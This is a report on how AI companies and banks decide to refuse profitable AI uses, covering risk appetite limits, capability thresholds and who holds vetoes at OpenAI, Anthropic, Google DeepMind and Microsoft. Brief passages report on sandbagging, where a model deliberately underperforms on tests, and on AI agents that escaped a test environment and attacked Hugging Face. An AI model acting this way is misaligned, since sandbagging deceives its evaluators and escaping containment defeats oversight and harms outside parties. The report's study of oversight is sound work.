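# How Companies Decide That a Profitable AI Use Is Off Limits

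## What does it mean for a company to rule out a profitable use of AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes turn down profitable business. For example, a cloud provider might decline a contract, a software firm might remove a feature before launch, or a developer might train a model and then not release it. The people who decide may fear a lawsuit, a scandal, or harm to those the system would affect, and often they fear more than one of these. A company draws a red line when it says it will not pursue a use, product or release no matter how profitable it would be, but most refusals are less absolute.

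In 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud unit to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But a Google committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project (Reuters, 2021). The committee reasoned that a system that learned from past lending risked repeating past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

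*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses "non-development" for a decision not to build a proposed system and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. Both terms apply whatever the reason, including a lack of money. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment more narrowly, as a decision from above to give up a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below". Under either definition, a company that only repairs a system has not abandoned it. The broader definition includes a company that drops a hiring tool because it picks bad candidates, even though that company has not ruled out any use of AI.

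### Five outcomes that look alike from outside

In a permanent refusal, a company names no circumstances that would change its answer. IBM came close to this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked it to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board declined, concluding that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. Reuters mentions no condition under which IBM would reconsider. Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service altogether. Later managers can still reverse a refusal that was meant to be permanent.

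Google's refusal on lending was conditional. Along with the vote, the committee adopted a policy of skipping every financial deal related to creditworthiness until the company could resolve its concerns about bias. It told the sales team that the unit still aimed to develop credit products once research into unfair bias had caught up. This was still a real refusal, since Google would stay out of the market for good if the research never resolved those concerns. But the policy is loose because "caught up" is not a measurable test, which leaves whoever applies it a good deal of discretion.

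A company that approves a product with restrictions still sells it. Microsoft had developed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample, which might restore speech to people who had lost it but might also help someone fake a politician's voice. Its review panel debated the software for more than two years, then approved the full release of the product, Custom Neural Voice, in February 2021. Microsoft required proof that the person whose voice was copied had consented, and a team that included staff trained in its AI policy had to approve purchases.

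Those two years were also a delay. In a plain delay, the company still intends to go ahead but postpones the date, perhaps because testing is unfinished. An outsider may be unable to tell this apart from a conditional refusal for months or years, since in both cases the product has not appeared.

Companies also drop AI projects that did not work or did not pay. Amazon's recruiting engine raised ethical problems and also performed poorly. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a team that had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers made the programs neutral to particular terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not find other ways to discriminate.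 The project is hard to count as a refusal on principle, because the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results "almost at random", and executives lost hope in it. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, and one insider told Dastin that a new team had since formed to try again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Only the permanent refusal and the refusal until conditions change are refusals on principle, because they are the only ones in which a company gives up revenue it believes it could earn. The other three can involve sincere ethical worries, so the distinction depends on whether the company would still have said no if the product had worked and customers had wanted it.

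Outsiders rarely get a straight answer about why an organisation dropped an AI project. Stanford University's language model Alpaca drew criticism over misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that when the project ended, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it. The conditions for reviving a project may be a better clue to whether it was ruled out. Practitioners whom Chappidi and Singh surveyed said their organisations might return to dropped systems given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", and a project that is waiting for staff has not been forbidden.

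### What a company can refuse

The narrowest refusal is to turn down one customer's deal while keeping the product on sale. Several such refusals can lead to a rule. Google's committee had rejected three similar lending proposals in the year before it adopted its general policy, and by then both the ethics and the sales side wanted a broader ruling.

A company can also refuse to offer a particular product feature to any customer. Since 2015, Google had sold a cloud service that sorted photographs of people by whether they expressed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Another of its committees blocked a plan to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. Google's reviewers worried, among other things, that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Google kept selling the original four while the committee reviewed them.

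Withholding a whole model is a much larger step. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, sell systems that customers can put to thousands of uses, so holding one back means giving up the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its large-scale risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The rule also covers the company's own use of the model, which matters because a lab can decline to sell a model and still run it in-house.

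The fourth thing a company can refuse is further training. This refusal comes earliest, before anyone knows quite what the finished model could do. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under a voluntary international scheme, commits the company to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk in a highly capable model that it cannot sufficiently reduce, until safeguards have improved enough.

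### One project, from proposal to monitoring

Suppose a business-software company wants to sell a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant. Both the company and the orderly procedure it follows here are invented. Most practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to build an AI system, but large companies that have one tend to follow roughly the sequence below.

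The process starts when the product team writes a proposal that describes what the tool does, who would buy it, what data it learns from and what it should earn. This team is the first of the three lines of defence, a scheme that divides duties between the business that takes a risk, the risk staff who challenge it and the auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the scheme in 2013 and later dropped "defense" from its title. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the scheme to AI providers, where the first line is the department that develops and operates the system. That department owns the risk, so it remains responsible for a biased hiring tool even after sending a form to another team.

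The next step is screening, a quick sort to decide how much scrutiny the proposal needs. At Microsoft, a "restricted use" carries specific limits on development or deployment. A "sensitive use" is one that could seriously affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and the team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and go through extra steps. The invented applicant scorer would be a sensitive use because it affects who gets a job. Microsoft also has "unsupported uses", for which it did not design or evaluate the system; using the scorer to choose which existing employees to dismiss might be one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. This screening depends on teams recognising that a project is sensitive.

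The second line, the risk specialists, does the review. For the applicant scorer, they would ask whose past hiring decisions the model learned from and whether it gives equally qualified men and women similar scores. Amazon's experience suggests they should not be satisfied if engineers only delete a few offending words. They might also ask, as IBM's board did about fever detection, whether the customer could get the same result with a less intrusive method.

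These reviewers' power is less settled than the diagram of three lines implies. Marks compares the successive versions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. In 2020 the second line oversaw the first, whereas the 2026 wording gives it "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Marks, who sees risk staff as advisers to decision-makers, prefers the new wording but complains that it is so broad that the finance department and even production supervisors might count as second line. A more practical difficulty for a company trying to hold a limit is that the power to challenge a project does not include the power to stop it, which has to come from the company's own rules. The European Commission code does address independence. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient for larger companies, the executive who monitors these risks must not also run research or product development.

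Somebody then has to make the decision. If one person's or committee's refusal is enough to stop the project, that person or committee is a veto holder. Ideally they measure the case against limits already on paper, including the board's statement of how much risk the firm will accept. For the applicant scorer, the five outcomes might read like this:

- The company will never sell software that scores job applicants.
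- It will not sell the tool until the tool passes a bias test on each customer's own data.
- It will sell the tool now, but only to employers who agree that a person reads every application.
- It will launch in the autumn instead of the spring, when testing is complete.
- It will stop, because the scores predict job performance no better than chance.

The head of product may appeal a decision because the reviewers seem too cautious, or a reviewer may appeal because the restrictions seem too weak. The escalation path is the route by which such a dispute moves to people with more authority. Microsoft's panel, for instance, consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, about voice cloning. An override occurs when a senior executive tells the product team to go ahead despite the assigned reviewers' objections.

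Once customers have the tool, the company monitors complaints and scoring patterns and checks whether employers still read every application. It may reopen the decision, as Google did with its expression-sorting service about six years after launch. Internal audit, the third line, would examine the file on the applicant scorer to check that the review took place, that the reviewers had the test results, and that the restrictions were written into customers' contracts. Auditors report to the board without "decision-making authority" (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*), so they can tell the board that the veto is not applied in practice, but they cannot block the tool themselves.

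### Why the evidence is skewed

Companies make nearly all of these decisions in private, and the ones that become public are not a representative sample. Chappidi and Singh give the best measure of this bias, because they studied abandoned AI systems using both public records and a survey. In a public database of AI incidents, they found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them, and organisations had dropped 77 only after putting them into use. The practitioners they surveyed described 17 cases in which a project stopped or, in their view, should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only three, while 14 involved development problems such as poor data or weak performance.

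The gap is expected because the database exists to collect harms and controversies. The survey can't reliably correct for this, since it covers only 28 people recruited through professional networks. Still, it gives reason to doubt both conclusions that someone would draw from the news alone, that companies mostly abandon AI for ethical reasons and that they mostly do so late.

The public learns about refusals on principle mainly from companies that want credit for them. The Google, Microsoft and IBM decisions described above became public because Reuters interviewed the companies' AI ethics chiefs. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* covered Microsoft's refusals to build and deploy certain applications, using a Microsoft report as its source. These accounts may be accurate, but the companies chose which refusals to describe,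 and they had little reason to pick the ones they later regretted or reversed.

Companies don't publicise overrides. They come out through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, which over-represent cases where something went badly wrong. The survey is a rare source of more ordinary examples. In five of the 17 cases, the organisation carried on although the practitioner thought it should have stopped. One practitioner had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Some of the five may not be overrides in the strict sense, because the practitioner may not have been assigned to review the project.

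Quiet refusals rarely become public. A manager hears an idea, talks to a lawyer and drops it, leaving no product, no incident and usually no document. Even Amazon's project, which ran for years, became public only because five people spoke anonymously to a reporter. New disclosure rules may not help much. Under the European Commission code, before a company puts a model on the market, it explains to regulators why it judged the model's risks acceptable, so a model that never goes on the market triggers no report. The company must also keep records of key risk decisions, but regulators see those only on request.

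## How does a company write down what it will not do?

Reviewers can stop a profitable project more easily if the company set its limits before anyone proposed it. Banks have the most practice at writing such limits, because their supervisors press them to. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published *Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which gave large banks a common vocabulary.

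### From a board's statement to a unit's limit

A bank's risk capacity is the most risk it can take on before it breaches its capital or cash requirements or fails in its duties to customers and investors. Its risk appetite is the amount and type of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. Similarly, a family that can barely afford a £400,000 mortgage might decide to borrow no more than £250,000.

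The board approves a risk appetite statement that puts the bank's choice in writing. The FSB asks that the statement use words as well as numbers, so that it also covers risks that are hard to measure, such as unethical conduct. But a sentence like "we have a low appetite for misleading customers" doesn't help a product manager decide whether to launch a product. The bank therefore turns the statement into risk limits, measurable ceilings that divide the total risk it will accept among business units, products and types of risk. For example, if the directors would accept £100 million of loan losses in a bad year, they might allow £45 million for mortgages, £30 million for credit cards and £15 million for business lending, and keep £10 million in reserve.

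The FSB wants limits to be specific, measurable, and based on assumptions about the future as well as past results. Each limit should follow from the bank's own decision about what it will accept, and the FSB tells banks not to base limits purely on what competitors do or settle for the regulator's minimum.

### What supervisors expect for AI

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on the risks of banks' models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

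The agencies kept the central idea of the old guidance, "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. The experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence "to effect any change". Influence is the most useful requirement for a company that wants its limits to hold, because a challenge isn't effective if a bank's sales side can ignore a specialist's finding that a lending model is unreliable.

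The guidance gives banks considerable discretion. The agencies say validation, the check that a model works as intended, generally happens before first use, but they accept that a bank with "an urgent business need" may use a model earlier, with extra controls such as closer monitoring. A product team with a deadline will often believe its need is urgent. The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

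The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It therefore applies to a statistical model that scores a loan applicant but not to a chatbot that answers the applicant's questions. The agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for what the guidance excludes. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

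On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", a term taken from a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying each use by the harm a failure could do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. The sophistication of the technology matters less: a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no new expectations for banks. Examiners can still question banks about AI, and *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that they were already asking in routine examinations about AI governance, suppliers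 and "kill switches" for shutting systems down.

Singapore has gone further on paper. On 7 October 2026, its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to assign clear accountability for AI risks, maintain controls throughout a system's life and manage the risks from suppliers' AI, all in proportion to the risk. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the oversight requirements and until October 2028 to put the life-cycle controls in place, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also intends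 to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

US and Singaporean regulators differ on whether AI needs its own line in the board's risk appetite statement. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, because an AI error is still an operational, compliance or credit problem. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Singapore draft, says the draft asked boards to add "AI risk appetite and thresholds" to their existing frameworks. If a bank files chatbot errors under general customer complaints, it may never set a limit for them. But a single appetite for "AI risk" would cover both the chatbot and a fraud detector, which have almost nothing in common. It is probably sensible to set limits for each use, wherever the board records them.

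### A chatbot with a limit of 150

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 2 million loan enquiries a year. The board will tolerate serious misinformation in 1 answer out of 10,000, or 200 cases a year. The bank sets the risk limit lower, at 150, and adds a warning level at 100.

| Level | Serious errors a year | Errors per 10,000 enquiries | What happens when the chatbot reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 | 0.5 | The product manager explains the errors and proposes a fix |
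| Risk limit | 150 | 0.75 | The bank confines the chatbot to general information and sends loan questions to staff |
| Risk appetite | 200 | 1 | The board decides whether the chatbot has a future |

The bank's risk capacity is higher still, perhaps at the point where compensation and penalties would use up some of the capital it must hold. The bank should also add up the cases during the year, not just in December. If it has found 50 by the end of April, the chatbot is on course for 150 by the end of the year, and the manager already needs to explain why.

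The gap between 150 and 200 provides a margin of caution and allows for poor measurement. Many customers never learn that an answer was wrong, so the bank has to pay people to read a sample of conversations. If the chatbot makes 200 serious errors a year and they read 20,000 conversations, or 1%, they should expect to find only two. About one time in seven they would find none. If they read 200,000, they should expect to find 10 errors at the warning level, 15 at the limit and 20 at the top of the board's risk appetite. Even then, they would find 10 or fewer about 12% of the time with a chatbot running at the limit, and about 1% of the time with one making the full 200. A bank that reads only a few thousand conversations can't tell whether it is keeping to a limit this fine.

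The wording matters as much as the arithmetic because somebody has to define "serious", and the manager whose product is close to the limit has a reason to prefer a narrow definition. A wrong interest rate surely counts, but a wrong processing time that leads a customer to miss a house purchase is less clear. The bank must also choose between a rate, which is easier for a growing business to meet, and a count. If enquiries double to 4 million, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows 400 misinformed customers, whereas a fixed limit of 150 forces the bank to halve the chatbot's error rate.

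### A rule that profit can't buy out

The limit of 150 caps how many customers the bank may misinform for the sake of a cheaper service, so it isn't a red line. A red line would be a rule such as "no loan refusal without human review".

Suppose the bank refuses 90,000 applications a year and a proper review of each takes ten minutes. The reviews would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time employees. If the review requirement were an ordinary risk limit, a manager could argue for skipping the clearest 30,000 refusals, since that would save three salaries and cause very few mistakes. The absolute rule would still require those reviews, regardless of the savings or the error rate.

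This has a drawback, because the manager's numbers will sometimes be right. A board might still want the rule because it believes people who are refused credit are owed a human decision, whatever the error rate. It might also expect that accepting one well-argued exception will lead to many more being proposed. An absolute rule is also far easier to check. One unreviewed refusal is a breach, and an auditor can find it in the loan records without reading 200,000 conversations.

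Since nobody can bargain over the number, people try to stretch the wording instead. An employee who clicks "confirm" every eight seconds is arguably reviewing refusals. If the chatbot tells a customer that an application is unlikely to succeed and the customer gives up, the bank has turned somebody away without recording a refusal. To close these gaps, the bank could require that the reviewer see the whole file and have the power to reverse the decision, and it could treat discouraging answers as refusals. It could also track how often reviewers reverse the model, since a rate of zero would mean that either the model is remarkably good or nobody is really reviewing its decisions.

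### Banned uses, review categories and capability thresholds

Companies that build AI for others write limits in three main forms. The simplest is a list of banned uses. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, but Google removed the list in February 2025. The list covered weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technologies that go against international law and human rights. It also covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google allowed itself to proceed with these if it believed that the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risks".

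A list works well for uses the company foresaw and can describe. A salesperson can read it before spending six months on a deal, and outsiders can hold the company to it. It also takes little effort to write, which may be why, in Waystone's account of the Singapore draft, MAS expected even institutions that use little AI to have rules on allowed and disallowed uses. But a list doesn't cover a use nobody thought of, and it is hard to apply to a general-purpose product when the customer chooses the use after buying it. The people who interpret the list, at least at first, are usually the ones closest to the deal, who know what the contract is worth when they decide, for example, whether software that sorts drone footage is a weapon.

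Microsoft relies more on categories that trigger a review. Of the three described earlier, restricted uses are the closest to a ban. Microsoft said in April 2025 that its Office of Responsible AI defines them and updates them from time to time. Sensitive uses get extra review, after which Microsoft may or may not go ahead. Unsupported uses include those that Microsoft recommends customers avoid, and product teams are supposed to identify them while assessing a system's impact. This category is the weakest limit, since Microsoft may already have been paid by the time a customer ignores the recommendation.

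Microsoft defined the sensitive-use category by consequences, which helps teams recognize a sensitive product even if it isn't on a list. They only have to see that it could affect somebody's job, safety or rights. This seems to help with new technology. Microsoft found that more than 30% of its sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026 concerned agentic AI, a kind of product that few companies sold when it began these reviews. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases, so the process reaches individual deals as well as standard products. But these figures don't show how many projects Microsoft refused, and a company could review every sensitive case and approve them all. The process also misses any project that the product team fails to flag. The Office of Responsible AI has wide discretion over the projects it reviews, so two similar proposals could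 end differently.

AI labs use a third form, the capability threshold, in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies they publish on which model abilities require which safeguards. A lab can't list every use of a general-purpose model, so it asks what the model can do. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities, with two thresholds for each. For biology, a model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

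A model rated High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside customers get it. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Neither rating permanently rules out selling the model.

OpenAI set fixed baselines for these thresholds. It measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and the help a researcher gets against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. With a fixed baseline, a lab can't excuse each new model as only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

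Capability thresholds can stop a dangerous model before anyone has misused it, which neither a list nor a review of customers' plans can do. But they cover a narrow set of harms. OpenAI counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that misleads borrowers would not qualify, nor would a hiring tool biased against women. OpenAI says that other safeguards deal with smaller harms. Some catastrophic risks also failed to meet all the criteria, so OpenAI put nuclear and radiological abilities in a lower tier for further research.

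These thresholds also depend on tests, and a model may do worse on a test than it could in real use. OpenAI listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as a research topic. It proposed either finding better ways to draw out the model's abilities or assuming the worst. Specialists must interpret the test results because a phrase like "meaningful help" has no standard unit of measurement. At OpenAI, an internal committee makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can accept or reject.

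Microsoft combines these forms. It applies its use categories to products and has a separate framework for highly capable models, covering weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft says it can release models it rates as low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but those it rates high or critical need further review and mitigation first. It has since updated the framework to cover the risk of losing control of a system. Using both forms makes sense because an ordinary model can do harm when used in hiring, and a highly capable one can be dangerous whatever the customer says it is for.

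### How much risk is too much?

A bank's board starts with the amount of harm it will accept and works back to a limit. AI labs mostly set limits without first stating that amount. OpenAI defines severe harm and lists the abilities that would raise the danger, but it never gives the probability of severe harm it would accept. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A bank's board that took this approach to the chatbot would define serious misinformation and then ask for sufficiently little of it, without giving a number.

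In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies set risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. In their example, a company would say that its model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because people care about harm and a capability is only one of its causes. A weaker model that millions of people can use may be less safe than one with a dangerous ability and strong safeguards.

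Nobody can measure such a risk well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five groups a year would attempt a biological attack, a model raises each group's chance of making a working weapon by one percentage point, and one weapon in ten gets past the remaining obstacles. The model then adds 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one attack in about 5,400 years to one in about seven. People at the company who wanted to release the model and people who wanted to stop it could both find defensible inputs to support their position.

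For this reason Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds rather than on risk estimates. A company would first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set the capability thresholds. The researchers also think that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. This seems right to me for banks too, but the reason is even stronger for AI labs, since most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are neither customers nor shareholders of the lab.

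Later work has moved in the direction they proposed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) turns a stated risk tolerance into paired indicators: if a model's measured ability reaches one level, the company's safeguards must reach another, so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. Under the European Commission's 2025 code of practice, signatories are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin serves the same purpose as the gap between 150 and 200 in the chatbot example. Signatories still choose their own tiers, however, so a lab can set them loosely enough to allow a release it wants.

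### Can a risk appetite become a paper exercise?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, doubted the whole approach before the FSB wrote its principles. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), he argued that a narrow idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. Banks had treated appetite as a fixed quantity set by the board, which managers then compared with measured risk. Power thought that an organisation's real appetite comes from continuing argument and decision-making, in which values count as much as metrics.

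He also thought that risk management had come to follow "the logic of the audit trail". Staff produce evidence that they followed a process, and everyone is reassured whether or not the process dealt with the danger. The largest dangers may come from connections between firms, which a company's own forms tend not to cover.

This could happen with the chatbot. Each month the board gets a chart showing two errors, well below the warning level, and moves to the next item. Nobody asks whether the sample was large enough, or whether a chatbot should be advising people on loans at all. If five other banks bought the same model, all six could mislead borrowers in the same way in the same week, and each bank's chart might have looked fine until then.

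The best reply to Power is that without written limits, a reviewer with a worry usually has to argue from scratch against a product head with a revenue forecast, rather than having a richer discussion about values. With a limit of 150, the reviewer only has to show that the count is 151, and the product head has to explain why the bank should ignore its own rule. The written limit also leaves a record, so directors can't easily say later that nobody told them. Power objected to treating the number as the whole of risk appetite, so a company can accept his complaint and still set one. The FSB's principles partly address his complaint by calling for qualitative statements and attention to conduct. Effective challenge addresses it more directly, because a review that can't change anything doesn't count as effective.

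The reply is convincing for harms that a company can define and count, such as wrong answers about loans. It is weaker on whether to enter a business at all, because that requires the board to make a value judgement that can't be based on an error rate alone. One way to test any written limit is to ask which product the company delayed, changed or dropped because of it. If nobody can name one after several years, Power's description probably fits.

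## Who inside the company can say no?

A written limit does little unless somebody has the power to enforce it, and some people have more of that power than others. An adviser gives an opinion that the people in charge may ignore. A veto holder can stop a project but can't order it to go ahead, while a final decision-maker can do both. If the bank's chatbot went over its limit of 150 serious errors, a compliance analyst might advise switching it off, the chief risk officer might have the power to do so, and the chief executive might decide whether to turn it back on.

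It also matters what happens when a veto holder does nothing, and companies tend to use the word "oversight" for arrangements with opposite results. If a product can't launch until a committee signs a form, a committee that is busy or hasn't heard about the product holds it up. But if the committee can only reverse a launch that managers have already approved, the same inaction lets the product through.

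### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as actual control over decisions. A chief executive who signs whatever the safety team recommends has formal authority, while the safety team has real authority.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each puts effort into finding out which projects are good. If the boss finds out, the boss picks. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss follows the subordinate's recommendation, provided their interests overlap enough. If the boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate controls the decision with probability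 (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a chief executive understands the risks of 20% of launches without help, and a safety team understands 90%. The team then controls the decision on the 72% of launches (0.8 × 0.9) that it understands and the chief executive doesn't, even without any formal power. If launches come so fast that the chief executive understands only 5% of them and the team only 50%, the team's share falls to 47.5%, and the share whose risks nobody understands rises from 8% to 47.5%. The boss and subordinate in the model would do nothing in those cases, but a company that has announced a launch date may well launch anyway. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, complained that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*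 (2026).

The product team usually knows a system best, so it can gain real authority in the same way. An executive who hears only from that team will tend to do what it wants. Aghion and Tirole also found that a boss who intervenes more often discourages the subordinate from investigating, because the work is more likely to go to waste. An override can therefore do harm beyond one bad decision, since reviewers who expect to be overruled may investigate less carefully.

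### Decision rights at four companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards for each release that the Preparedness Framework covers. It can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. OpenAI gives the group no veto, and leadership can decide without it, so the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A chief executive could therefore wait for sceptical members' terms to end. But OpenAI promises to record the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an override would be hard to hide from staff.

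The board has more formal power. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of that change, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware got two commitments in return. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, and directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions. But OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security". When the group wrote in September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, and the only board power it mentions is reversing leadership's decisions.

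The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also delayed others by asking for more data, and Kolter said it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that the committee has real authority over releases. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models were delayed and for how long, because a company could easily agree to a two-week delay that cost it little money.

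The committee's main weakness is its access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff to oversee the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes. If it hadn't, it couldn't have used its power to halt a model in June, and the responders had the real authority.

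OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, also has the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee large-scale risks for EU purposes. It does not explicitly give that board the power to stop a release. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking this framework, but it refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on releases.

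Anthropic gives more power to a named official. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether to proceed. This seems to mean that either can block a model. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan could therefore understand the reports without much help, but he was also a senior leader of the research under review.

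Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint a majority of the directors but cannot directly veto a model, so trustees who objected to one would have to work through the directors they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

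At Google DeepMind, a team cannot release a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds until a governance body finds the team's safety case adequate. The company's 2025 framework gives three councils as examples, including the AGI Safety Council, which deals with risks from very capable future systems. On paper, the governance body can block a release, but Google can choose which council has that power. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, confirm how dangerous a highly capable model is before and after safeguards are applied.

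The table simplifies these published rules for the most capable models.

| Company | Who advises | Who can block | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or a designate |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
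| Google DeepMind | The team that writes the safety case | The council that reviews it | Google's management, once a council accepts the case |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Microsoft's senior management |

Everyone in the blocking column except OpenAI's board committee works for the company whose model they might block.

### OpenAI's vetoes over training runs

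OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement for training than it has for releases. On 28 September 2026, during a pause in training its latest models, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it earns. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases, as in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

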